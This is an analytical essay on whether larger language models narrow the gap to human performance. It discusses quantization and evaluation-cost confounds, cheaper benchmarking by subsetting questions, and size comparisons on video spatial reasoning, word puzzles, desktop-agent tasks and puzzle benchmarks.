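Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision by rounding them, and 4 bits allow only 16 possible levels. The rounding can make a model worse, and Kaesberg and colleagues expect that it lowered the 397B model's accuracy. Their main finding still holds because it compares each model with itself on differently drawn versions of the same puzzles, but a comparison between model sizes is more likely to be affected by the rounding.

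When the puzzle symbols were written as words, the compressed 397B model solved 48.4% and the uncompressed 27B model 37.6%. That is a gain of about 9 points per tenfold increase in size. If compression cost the larger model 4 points, the true figure would be nearly 13. (The 4 points are only an illustration, since the researchers couldn't run the uncompressed model to find out.)

There is no standard correction for the performance a model loses when it is compressed. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 76 compressed configurations from five model families on 11 benchmarks. At the same number of bits, some models kept most of their performance and others lost a great deal, depending on model size, compression method and task.

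Compressing every model equally doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that at 4 bits, Qwen3-30B lost less than 4 points on most reasoning tasks, while Qwen3-4B had a large drop on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Scores on general benchmarks usually changed little. If small models lose more, compressing all sizes makes the curve on a reasoning benchmark too steep, while compressing only the largest makes it too flat. Compressed reasoning models also tend to write more tokens, which offsets some of the savings and could push more answers past the length limit.

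A useful check is to run one of the smaller models with and without compression and report the difference. This shows whether the task is sensitive to compression, though it gives only a rough idea of how much performance is lost at 397B.

Renting the large model through an API avoids the memory problem but can reintroduce the confound without the researcher knowing. Kapoor and colleagues found that aggregators such as OpenRouter, which route requests to various hosts, could by default serve different quantizations of a model under one name. Some providers also replaced a model's weights without notice.

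### Agents and repeated runs

Costs rise quickly when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Kapoor and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a shared system for testing agents, to make 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. These cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. They mostly made one attempt per task in each configuration. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight attempts per task would have raised the total to about $320,000.

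Budget limits can exclude the models that matter most for the top of a curve. Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the more expensive Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, because they estimated that running Opus would cost about $20,000.

One run of GAIA, a benchmark of 165 assistant tasks that call for web search and reasoning, cost $2,829. HAL's results page *o3 Medium (April 2025)* shows that the run used OpenAI's o3 with a general-purpose scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and controls its steps. It scored 28.5%. With a different scaffold, the same model scored 32.7% for $136. Most of the $2,829 was therefore due to the scaffold, so it is not the normal price of testing a frontier model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives median costs of $140 for a GAIA run and roughly $800 for running one agent through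 the set of HAL benchmarks it analyzes.

Ordinary question-and-answer tests can also be expensive when there are enough of them. HELM, a collection of language tests from 2022, had 42 scenarios. According to Hugging Face, running an open model through it took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours, with the two models of around 175B parameters at the top of that range. Testing the most expensive closed model, the 178B J1-Jumbo, cost $10,926, and testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000.

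### Running fewer questions

Running only some of a benchmark's questions saves money. This can work well for static benchmarks, where a model answers once and doesn't act. Hugging Face describes research that cut HELM's computation by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another project reduced MMLU, an exam on academic subjects, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

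Agent benchmarks shrink much less. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts had solved, since tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails do little to show which agent is better. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average correlation between the reduced and full rankings was at least 0.90 in every type of test. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less stable. Their R², the share of the variation in scores that the prediction explains, fell from 0.90 in the easiest test to 0.54 in the hardest.

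This is a serious limitation for anyone studying the gap to human performance. A ranking shows that the 32B model beat the 8B model, but calculating either model's gap to humans requires its actual score. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability.

Hard benchmarks pose a further problem because they may contain hardly any tasks of medium difficulty. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, only four of 65 tasks were in the 30–70% range. The filter also discards tasks that almost no existing model can do, so the shortened benchmark would not show if a much larger model started to solve them.

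More sophisticated methods use the results of other models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) starts with question-by-question results from about 30 models, chooses questions that track the overall score without duplicating each other, and fits a regression that predicts the full score from them. With 5% of the questions, the method predicted full scores more accurately than earlier methods, but it performed poorly when results from only a few models were available.

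Accurate prediction also depends on the new model resembling the earlier ones. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks and found that accuracy dropped markedly when the new model was stronger than the models used to fit the method. The largest model in a sweep is often stronger than those earlier models, and it is also the one researchers would most like to test with less compute.

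A random subset is the safe choice because it doesn't depend on how earlier models behaved, but it loses precision. For a model that gets 40% right, the standard error is 2.2 points with 500 questions and 6.9 with 50. Some papers, such as Puzzling-Bench, compromise by using a subset only for their most expensive models.

### Cheaper scores and dearer frontiers

Researchers who wait may pay less to reach the same benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) studied what it cost to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. The estimated factor was 5.3 for the GPQA Diamond science questions, 11.7 for competition mathematics and 4.7 for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench estimate rests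 on so few models that the data are also compatible with no fall at all.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the best models became larger and wrote longer reasoning. At these rates, if a frontier run costs $1,000 now, reaching the same score would cost $100–200 in a year, while running the new best model would cost $3,000–18,000. Averaged over all models, benchmarking costs stayed flat or rose.

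The cost of running a model of a given size probably falls more slowly than the cost of reaching a given score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold annual fall in the cost of reaching a given score to better algorithms, including distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Often this means that a smaller model, or one with fewer active parameters, now reaches the old score, which doesn't make a 400B model three times cheaper to run. The paper estimates that the hardware cost for a given level of performance falls by about 30% per year. The cost of a sweep over fixed model sizes probably falls at closer to that rate, with some help from better software and competition between providers.

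Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gives a larger estimate of the fall, 9 to 900 times per year. Gundlach and colleagues say their figure is lower partly because they priced whole benchmark runs, which include the extra tokens that reasoning models use. The two sources agree about costs at the frontier, where Cottier suggests that thorough and timely evaluation could cost millions of dollars per year.

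### Barriers that money doesn't remove

Most closed models would be missing from size charts even if they were free to run, because their developers don't disclose parameter counts. Outsiders' estimates are uncertain.

Limited access to model outputs is another barrier. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) studied whether a paragraph about a financial risk changes a model's investment judgment when the paragraph is part of a long company filing. They used Qwen3.5 models with 2B, 9B and 27B parameters. For open models, they read the probabilities of "sell" and "buy" from the model's output distribution. Commercial APIs don't provide these probabilities, so Liu and Liu asked the closed models to state a probability that the company would default. They never combined the two measures, so a closed model couldn't have been plotted on the same curve as the open ones even if its size had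 been public.

Researchers who study a model's internal workings have fewer models to choose from. Liu and Liu used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. Ready-made ones existed only for base models, which haven't had post-training, so they did their internal analysis on a 9B base model. They write that the choice was "dictated by instrumentation, not by behavior". Here the tools limited the choice of training stage rather than size, but researchers who depend on ready-made tools can only study models that already have them.

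With 2,000 tokens of text, the risk paragraph raised the 9B model's probability of selling by 3.2 points, but at 32,000 tokens and beyond its effect was indistinguishable from noise. The 27B model still showed an effect of 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens. If the researchers had stopped their sweep at 9B, they could easily have concluded that such models ignore the paragraph in any long document.

Open models also make results easier to reproduce, which Kaesberg and colleagues mention as an advantage of their selection. A downloaded model stays the same, while closed services sometimes change in ways that break an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues report that several of their agents stopped working when OpenAI removed a setting from the interface for two models.

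Some model sizes are also unavailable. Only one Qwen3 model has more than 32 billion parameters, and it is a mixture of experts. Even a lab with unlimited GPUs couldn't extend the dense Qwen3 curve to 70B or 400B, because Alibaba didn't release dense models of those sizes.

### Can't researchers just test a few frontier models?

Price is usually a weak reason for leaving frontier models out of a sweep on question-and-answer benchmarks. If a frontier model wrote 30,000 tokens on each of the 500 path puzzles, one pass would produce 15 million tokens. At the September 2025 prices that Kapoor and colleagues list, this would have cost $150 with OpenAI's GPT-5 and $1,125 with Claude Opus 4.1. Kaesberg and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, although a single pass with GPT-5 would have cost far less than their other runs. Price can be a good reason on agent benchmarks, as the $20,000 estimate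 for Online Mind2Web shows.

To measure the effect of size at the frontier, researchers need several models of known size with similar training, and usually only the developers have those. A frontier model's score can't be added to a plot of score against size if the model's size is unknown. Testing a developer's cheaper and more expensive models doesn't solve this, since the developer usually publishes neither their sizes nor how their training differed.

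A single score from a frontier model is still valuable. If the model has closed most of the gap to human performance, a flat curve up to 70B parameters was a poor guide to what AI models in general can do, even though outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from size.

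## Size comparisons inside open model families

In recent comparisons within open model families, larger models steadily narrowed the gap to human performance on some tasks, narrowed it up to a point on others, and barely changed it on still others.

Different parts of OVO-S-Bench show different patterns. Li and colleagues ran it on three open families that accept video: Qwen3-VL (2B to 235B), Qwen3.5 (0.8B to 397B) and InternVL-3.5 (1B to 241B). Each model received 128 frames, spaced evenly over the part of the video before the question, and answered multiple-choice questions with reasoning off. The questions have four levels:

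- **Perception** questions are about what the camera shows now, such as which of two pieces of furniture is closer.
- **Memory** questions are about things that have left the view, such as the room where a backpack last appeared.
- **Spatial reasoning** questions involve imagined changes and routes, such as whether a sofa would fit in a corner if someone turned it.
- **Map-building** questions are about the layout of the whole place, such as which rooms open onto the hallway.

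### Gaps that narrowed

Perception and memory scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Perception gained 13.9 points and memory 14.5 from the smallest Qwen3.5 model to the largest, or a little over 5 points each per tenfold increase in size. The gains were 20.3 and 16.2 points in InternVL-3.5, and 11.8 and 9.5 in Qwen3-VL.

Some of this happened among very small models. About 10 of the 13.9 points that Qwen3.5 gained in perception came between 0.8B and 4B. Since Li and colleagues describe map-building as levelling off from the middle sizes onward, it is fairer to start all four levels at the same size:

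| Level | Qwen3-VL, 4B → 235B | Qwen3.5, 4B → 397B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 43.3 → 52.5 | 45.4 → 49.6 | 93.2 |
| Memory | 48.2 → 55.2 | 48.2 → 55.4 | 81.0 |
| Spatial reasoning | 54.5 → 61.2 | 49.3 → 58.1 | 86.4 |
| Map-building | 41.4 → 45.7 | 38.7 → 45.4 | 79.2 |

The human scores come from people who watched the video once, before they knew the question, so the gaps to the better-matched human baseline are larger.

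On perception, memory and spatial reasoning, scores rise steadily with model size, but the hundredfold increase from 4B to the largest model closed only between 9% and 24% of the gap to human performance.

Spatial reasoning scores rose less evenly than the table suggests. Qwen3-VL scored 54.5 at 4B, 49.9 at 30B and 61.2 at 235B. In the InternVL-3.5 family, the dense 38B model scored 45.5, below the 30B mixture-of-experts model's 49.0. Li and colleagues suggest that spatial reasoning depends on the mix of training data as much as on size. The dips could also be due to chance. With 279 scored answers at this level, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so a dip of 4 or 5 points between two models isn't unusual.

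Size also helped on a very different task, the *New York Times* Spelling Bee. Tuck and Verma (2025) used 58 of these puzzles in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and the solver has to find words of at least four letters that use only those letters and include the central one. The puzzles appeared in June and July 2025, after Alibaba released Qwen3, so the Qwen3 models can't have memorised the answers.

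The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's words that are correct) with recall (the share of accepted words that the model found). With the best reasoning budget for each model, F1 rose 83%, from 0.187 at 4B to 0.343 at 32B, but the 32B model still found only 23% of the accepted words.

There is no human F1 to compare this with. For each word, the newspaper reports how many of 10,000 solvers found it, and some of them may have used the hints on the site. On average, people found 69% of words with seven or more letters, and their success rate on four-letter words was about 1.3 times as high. Small models' recall fell far more on long words, by a factor of up to 71, to 0.3%.

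Larger Qwen3 models found more words, but the words they missed were no closer to the ones people miss. The correlation between a word's difficulty for people and for the model stayed between 0.28 and 0.30 at all four dense sizes. About 91% of solvers found "data", for instance, while the tested model configurations missed it 94% of the time. (Thirty of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, half of them with reasoning off, so this miss rate mostly describes fairly weak solvers. Two closed models did much better overall.)

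### Gaps that narrowed and then levelled off

In *How Far Are We?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 97 problems from a Chinese mathematical modelling contest for postgraduates. Contestants turn a practical problem, such as tracking an aircraft by radar, into a mathematical model, solve it, and report the results. The study divided this work into seven stages, and a language model scored each from 0 to 10 using problem-specific criteria that experts had checked.

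From 7B to 72B, the Qwen2.5 models became better at identifying the problem and stating it formally, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. Liu and colleagues describe the best models as nearly expert in these early stages. But their main results include no scores for human contestants, so it's hard to tell whether the curve levelled off near the human level or well below it. The study also tested a 235B model, but it belongs to the newer Qwen3 generation, so it can't be used to extend the Qwen2.5 curve.

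In fiction, larger size seems to reduce one side effect of post-training, which is predictable prose. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, took short stories by professional writers and had models write the next sentence at many points. Each model scored its own sentence and the writer's for surprisal, which measures unpredictability and is calculated the same way as loss. A ratio of 1 between the writer's surprisal and the model's means that the model writes as unpredictably as the writer, and a higher ratio means that the model's prose is more predictable.

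For base models, the ratio on *New Yorker* stories was between 2.1 and 2.3. Post-training usually raised it, though by less in larger models. In the OLMo-2 family, the increase was 38% at 7B, 13% at 13B and 8% at 32B. In Gemma 3, it was 76% at 4B, 53% at 12B and 55% at 27B. The Gemma 3 increase did not shrink between 12B and 27B, although Sui describes a steady decline in both families.

These ratios partly reflect how familiar a model is with its own writing. When Sui used a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B, to score text from four post-trained models, the ratios fell to between 1.02 and 1.16. The two Gemma 3 models tested, 4B and 12B, then had the same average surprisal on the *New Yorker* stories, so the apparent benefit of size between them disappeared. Sui didn't rescore the OLMo-2 models, so it is unclear whether their improvement would remain. This weakens the finding that size offsets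 the effect of post-training.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 305 tasks on Linux desktops, provides the nearest case to a closed gap with human performance. Each task has about nine subgoals, which an agent must complete in order. Before testing agents, the researchers checked whether models could judge recordings of agents as well as people do. They used three closed OpenAI models of undisclosed size, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, and assumed that the more expensive ones are larger.

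At the highest reasoning setting, Luna agreed with the human annotators on whether a subgoal was complete 91.2% of the time, Terra 93.9% and Sol 94.1%. A second person agreed with them 95.6% of the time, so the gap to human performance shrank from 4.4 points with Luna to 1.7 with Terra and 1.5 with Sol. There was little left to gain, so the levelling off is not evidence against a benefit from size.

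### Gaps that stayed flat

The same judges barely improved from Luna to Sol on a related task, recognising impossible subgoals such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. On a measure that gives equal weight to possible and impossible cases, their agreement with people was 58.9 for Luna, 62.0 for Terra and 61.9 for Sol, compared with 91.6 for a second person. The cause seems to be partly a bias toward assuming that subgoals are possible. People marked 15.3% of cases as impossible, while Sol marked 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting and 9.7% with no reasoning.

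In the modelling contest, performance hardly improved between 7B and 72B on the later stages, which are solving the mathematical model, writing the code and analysing the results. Liu and colleagues report typical scores of 2 to 3 out of 10 for code and validation. Common faults were solutions that nobody could check, code that didn't run, and results that the language model never compared with anything.

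Size also made little difference to base models in Sui's study. The surprisal ratio changed by at most 0.13 between the smallest and largest base models in a family, in no consistent direction. Sui trusts another measure more, which compares how strongly each sentence depends on the story so far. On that measure, the gap shrank by about 9% from OLMo-2 7B to 32B and by 14% from Gemma 3 4B to 27B.

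The best-documented plateau is in map-building scores on OVO-S-Bench. Li and colleagues report that all three model families level off between 40 and 46 from the middle sizes onward, although Qwen3.5-27B reached 47.7. InternVL-3.5 scored 39.7 at 4B parameters and 40.5 at 241B, so sixty times the parameters added less than one point. This gain closed 2% of the gap between the 4B model and people who watched the video once.

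However, the map-building score is an average of three different tasks. The model has to give compass directions between places, identify which places connect, and pick the overhead map that matches the route in the video. The percentages imply that these tasks have 101, 120 and 53 questions respectively.

| Task | Qwen3-VL 4B | 32B | 235B | Qwen3.5 4B | 9B | 27B | 397B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
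| Directions | 25.7 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 27.7 | 25.7 | 35.6 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Connections | 70.0 | 68.3 | 70.8 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 |
| Map-matching | 28.3 | 22.6 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 20.8 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 71.7 |

Qwen3-VL gained almost 20 points on directions, about three times the standard error of that difference. Both families stayed close to chance on map-matching, where guessing would score 25, and the largest InternVL-3.5 model scored only 13.2. The three tasks have equal weight, so the 53 map-matching questions determine a third of the level's score.

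Without map-matching, the average would rise with model size from 47.9 to 58.2 in Qwen3-VL and from 46.8 to 54.8 in Qwen3.5, gains about as large as on the other levels. The claim that map-building doesn't improve with size is therefore too broad for the Qwen families. At least one family improved a lot on directions, and no model of any size could do map-matching at all.

### Capacity, data and interface

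In map-building and the later stages of mathematical modelling, an answer depends on many earlier steps, and one mistake can spoil the rest. Scores can therefore stay near the floor while the underlying ability improves. But this doesn't explain all the flat curves. Models' feasibility judgments seem to be biased, and predictable prose isn't caused by getting steps wrong, so it makes more sense to check the possible explanations task by task.

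Li and colleagues write that the bottleneck in map-building "is not a capacity problem", because even the largest models did poorly. Their reasoning experiments are better evidence for this. Turning reasoning on raised the map-building score by 10.0 points for both Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, without changing the number of parameters. That would put the 9B model at about 46.6, slightly above the 397B model with reasoning off.

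The letter puzzles show the same thing. Averaged over three token budgets, reasoning raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B by 0.134 and that of Qwen3-32B by 0.197. The percentage gains Tuck and Verma report imply that the two models scored about 0.05 and 0.12 without reasoning. So the 4B model with reasoning scored higher than the 32B model without it.

Size may still determine how much a model gains from reasoning. On letter puzzles, the benefit was greater at 32B than at 4B. On map-building, reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by only 1.5 points and lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 4.3. It also did little for larger models in the other families, changing Qwen3-VL-32B's score by −1.2 points and InternVL-3.5-38B's by +2.7. A sweep with reasoning off can't detect such an interaction, which could account for much of the benefit of size.

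The result of a size comparison can also depend on the token budget. With 4,000 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3's 30B mixture-of-experts model scored 0.058 on the letter puzzles, far below the dense 14B model's 0.289. With 8,000 tokens, it scored 0.310 and overtook the 14B model.

Another explanation is that the training data contain too little material relevant to these tasks. OSWorld-Pro gives the clearest evidence because it includes models of similar size from different generations. A model generated its tasks and people checked them. The score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol.

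| Qwen generation | 27B | 122B–125B |
|---|---|---|
| Older (3.6 at 27B, 3.5 at 122B) | 10.2 | 16.7 |
| Newer (3.8) | 32.1 | 55.1 |

The newer generation scored higher than the older one at about the same size, by 21.9 points at 27B and 38.4 points at around 125B. The newer 125B model also beat the far larger Kimi K3 (39.3), and the newer 27B model beat the 428B MiniMax M3 (28.9). Wang and colleagues conclude that training recipes may influence performance more than size alone.

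In the newer generation, the 125B model has 4.6 times as many parameters as the 27B model and scored 23.0 points higher. That difference is slightly larger than the gain between generations at 27B, so the table doesn't show that size is unimportant. Some of the difference may not be due to size, however, because the 27B model is dense and the 125B model is a mixture of experts. There is no human score for completing the tasks, so the results can't show how much of a gap to human performance remains.

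Recipe and size also seem to work together. One group of 79 tasks uses unfamiliar versions of Linux and unfamiliar desktops. On these, the older models scored 0.0 at 27B and 1.3 at 122B, while the newer ones scored 12.7 and 32.9. Anyone comparing only the two older models would have found that size made no difference on unfamiliar desktops. Once the training had improved, the larger model was far ahead. (The older pair comes from two generations, with the smaller model being the more recent, so it isn't a clean size comparison either.)

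The evidence on data is less encouraging for map-building. Li and colleagues tested 15 models that other groups had adapted for streaming video, spatial questions or robotics, and compared each with the general model it came from. Thirteen did worse on map-building, and the average change was −6.1 points. SenseNova-SI, which had trained on eight million spatial examples, lost 6.6 points. Adding current kinds of spatial data evidently doesn't help. But those examples mostly involve separate frames rather than a continuous walk through a building, so more suitable data might still help. Li and colleagues note that they didn't control for this difference.

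In fiction, training explains more than size does. Sui compared base and post-trained versions of the same models and found that the ratio rose sharply with post-training in several families, from 2.21 to 3.90 in Gemma 3 4B, for example. Mistral's 24B model showed no such rise, so post-training doesn't always make prose more predictable.

A flat curve can also come from how the test presents its questions or collects its answers. Li and colleagues varied which frames the models saw. Qwen3-VL-32B's map-building score was 33.2 with only the last frame, 41.2 with the standard, evenly spaced frames, and 45.8 with 128 frames taken mostly from the final 30 seconds. Changing the frames raised this model's score more than a sevenfold increase in size did.

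InternVL-3.5-38B scored 40.9 on map-building with only the last frame and 41.9 with all 128, so it seems to have gained almost nothing from the rest of the video. If the same is true of the smaller and larger InternVL-3.5 models, their flat curve may show roughly what a model scores by guessing from the final view and the wording of the options. That would mean none of these models had begun to build a map, and we couldn't use the curve to estimate how fast they would improve once they did.

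When Li and colleagues took all 128 frames from the part of the video that contained the evidence, the overall scores of five models rose by at most 0.3 points, so better frame selection alone doesn't solve the problem. The mistakes also differ by family. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-VL's wrong answers on map-building mostly relied on general expectations about buildings without citing anything in the video. InternVL-3.5 more often worked out directions but reversed them, which accounted for 27% to 30% of its errors. A remedy for one family may therefore not work for the other, even when their scores are similar.

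Language models may struggle with letter puzzles because their tokenizers split text into pieces larger than letters. Tuck and Verma tested whether the Qwen3 models did worse on words with more tokens, after controlling for the number of letters, and found no relationship (partial correlation −0.004). Token count is therefore unlikely to explain the models' trouble with long words. Tokenization could still make it harder to identify letters in general, since all the Qwen3 models use the same tokenizer and would all have this difficulty.

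Another setting may have lowered all the Qwen3 scores. Tuck and Verma ran these models with a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. In this task a model has to copy the words it found while reasoning into a final list, so the penalty could suppress correct answers. The penalty was the same at every size, so it probably affected the overall level of the scores more than the differences between sizes.

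In the modelling contest, every model worked through the same sub-tasks in the same order. Liu and colleagues found that later stages rarely corrected earlier mistakes. This may be partly due to the procedure, because a model that writes a report one part at a time has few chances to go back.

The scoring method matters just as much. An earlier rubric, which the researchers used for comparison, gave most reports between 6.5 and 8.5 regardless of quality. Its scores barely agreed with those of experts (0.012 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.673 for the new criteria). A sweep scored with that rubric would probably have produced flat curves near the top for every stage.

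### Which flat curves reach readers

The tasks in published size comparisons aren't a random sample. People build new benchmarks to find out what models can't do, and a benchmark that a 32B model already passes is harder to publish and less useful. Li and colleagues, for example, revised questions that a text-only model could answer. This is good practice, because such questions don't test vision, but it also removes many questions that models of any size could get right.

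Researchers may therefore never write a paper about the gap on tasks where it closes. For example, Google reported Gemma 3's steep rise on the MATH benchmark in a long list of results in its technical report, and the near-human verdicts of the GPT-5.6 judges are in the OSWorld-Pro paper's explanation of its scoring. Someone collecting papers about what models fail at would probably miss both.

Researchers also choose which results to emphasize within a paper. OVO-S-Bench compares three model families on four levels, which gives twelve curves of score against model size. Li and colleagues single out the curve for InternVL-3.5 on map-building, which is exceptionally flat. From the 4B model to the largest, map-building scores rose by 0.8 points in InternVL-3.5, 4.4 in Qwen3-VL and 6.6 in Qwen3.5, an average of 3.9.

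With 274 questions split unevenly over three tasks, each of those gains has a standard error of about 4 points if we don't pair the answers. If the true gain were 4 points in every family and the errors were independent, the smallest of the three measured gains would average about 0.6 points, very close to InternVL-3.5's gain. The data are therefore consistent with a small, real benefit of size in all three families, though it would not close much of a 40-point gap.

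Developers that release a model family in several sizes have the opposite incentive, because they want the larger models to look worth their cost, and they choose which benchmarks to list. Counting the results in release reports where scores rise with size would therefore overstate the benefit of size, just as counting flat results in benchmark papers understates it.

Existing studies establish that scores on some tasks barely improve with model size over the ranges tested, but they don't measure how common such tasks are. For a fairer estimate, researchers could choose a list of human-written benchmarks with usable human baselines before anyone sees the results, run one model family on all of them with reasoning on and off, and publish every slope of score against size.

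## Comparisons across families and with frontier models

A flat curve in one model family may be due to something about that family, such as its training data or tokenizer. This is less likely if families from other developers show the same flat curve. In that case, current methods may share a real weakness, the developers' training data may all lack the same kind of material, or a flaw in the test may hold every model back.

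### Gaps that appear in every family

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between two abilities of the same model, not the gap between models and people. In one test, a model is given a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either decides whether a single word fits the rule (judging) or writes out every word that fits (authoring). A program can apply the rule, so the answer key is complete and no model has to do the grading.

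Larger Qwen2.5 models were better at both judging and authoring. From 3B to 72B, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for authoring. The gap between the two scores was 0.34 at the smallest size and 0.25, 0.29 and 0.29 at the three larger ones, so a 24-fold increase in model size reduced the gap by only about 15%. Qwen3, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi-4 models also showed the gap.

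All of these models had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could reason first, its gap fell from 0.259 to 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results therefore don't show that language models can't write out complete sets. The families' results agreed at least partly because every model was tested under the same restriction, and testing more families under it wouldn't have revealed this.

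The models also interpreted the rules correctly, reaching an F1 of about 0.99 when asked to write the rule as a short program instead of listing the words.

Reasoning helped less on a second test, where no short rule was available. The models wrote test suites, which are sets of checks that decide whether a program is correct. Models that judged programs with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90 wrote suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, because the suites checked for things the task didn't require. With reasoning, the gap between judging programs and writing suites fell from 0.274 to 0.096 for a Claude Opus model, while GPT-5.1 didn't improve. This is better evidence of a shared weakness than the word lists, because the gap remained with reasoning in models from two developers.

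Dai (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, looked for a shared weakness in a much larger group of 205 models by measuring how many items each could count before it got the total wrong more often than not. Wherever Dai could locate this limit, the model's counting failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Over the release years in the sample, the median limit rose 1.6-fold, while the length of text that models accept rose about 80-fold.

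Reasoning didn't change the median counting limit across 77 matched pairs. Dai also looked inside six open models and found that the count could still be read from their early layers after the final answers had become wrong, so the information was present but didn't reach the answer. A faulty answer key can't explain that, and missing training data seems unlikely to. The exact limits are less certain, because changing the counted symbol or the separator between items changed a model's limit severalfold.

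### Nine models on the same puzzles

All nine models attempted the same 255 human-written puzzles in Puzzling-Bench, so agreement can be checked question by question. Sharma and colleagues also broke down the scores by the date each puzzle appeared online.

| Model | All 255 puzzles (%) | Posted 2020 or earlier | Posted May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.8 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 60.7 |
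| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 56.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0 | 61.3 | 53.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 32.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 33.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.3 | 29.6 | 19.6 |

These scores can't be plotted against model size because Kimi K3 is the only tested model with a public parameter count. (The study also used Llama and Qwen models of 8B and 14B, but only to grade answers.) Comparing generations is also difficult because Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 could reason without limit, while their successors ran at medium effort.

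Slow models get a small advantage because the scores leave out puzzles on which a model timed out. When the researchers reran Grok 4.7 on 26 of the puzzles it hadn't answered, its score fell from 55.0% to 50.6% under the scoring they used then.

Every model did worse on the newest puzzles than on the oldest. The models may have remembered old puzzles from their training data, but that wouldn't easily explain the largest drop, which was Grok 4.7's. Its training data extend to June 2026, so none of the newest puzzles came out after its training data end. The same is true of Sonnet 5.5, which had the third-largest drop. Newer puzzles may instead be harder in ways that hurt weaker models more. There are only 56 of them, so each drop has a standard error of about 8 points, and only the three largest drops are clearly distinguishable from noise.

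Two other sets of puzzles give a rough check on these results. Sonnet 5 scored within a point of its result on the 255 shared puzzles when tested on 927 from the wider collection. Opus 4.8 scored 11 points lower on a set of 197 than on the shared puzzles, so its shared-set score may be too high. The two best models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, also tried 100 puzzles with pictures and scored 64.5% and 54.5%. Without the pictures they scored 28.1% and 31.6%, so about 30% of these puzzles could be solved from the text alone.

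The models tended to fail on the same puzzles. Of the 193 puzzles to which all nine gave usable answers, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 45 and Opus 5.5 failed 54. If their failures had been unrelated, we would expect both to fail about 13 puzzles, but they both failed 33. There were also 17 puzzles that no model solved, where unrelated failures would probably have produced none.

This doesn't show that the models share a defect, since some puzzles are harder than others for anyone. The types of unsolved puzzle are more informative. Riddles made up 75 of the 193 puzzles but only three of the 17 unsolved ones, while ciphers, cryptic clues and hidden messages were overrepresented.

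Some of the 17 may be unsolvable as the models saw them. The researchers converted each post from a web page to plain text, so a message hidden in the formatting could have disappeared. The answer key may also have problems. One author, who knows the site, estimates that about 1% of accepted answers are wrong (about two of the 193 puzzles) and that 5% of puzzles have more than one valid answer (about ten). Some of these puzzles are probably among the unsolved ones. People should try to solve the 17 from the same plain text before anyone treats them as a limit of current AI.

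The main results include no score for a typical person. The site's users as a group score close to 100% by construction, because the dataset contains only puzzles with an accepted answer, and someone other than the poster supplied that answer in 98.7% of cases. The fair comparison is with the models as a group. If a puzzle counts as solved when any of the nine models solves it, the models solved 91.2% of the 193 puzzles, compared with 76.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol alone.

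The families had different strengths. Logical deduction was the easiest or second-easiest common category for Kimi K3 and all five Claude models, while GPT-6.1 Sol did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes. These differences probably come from training, and they mean a sweep in one family can miss abilities that another has.

### A twofold lead on letter puzzles

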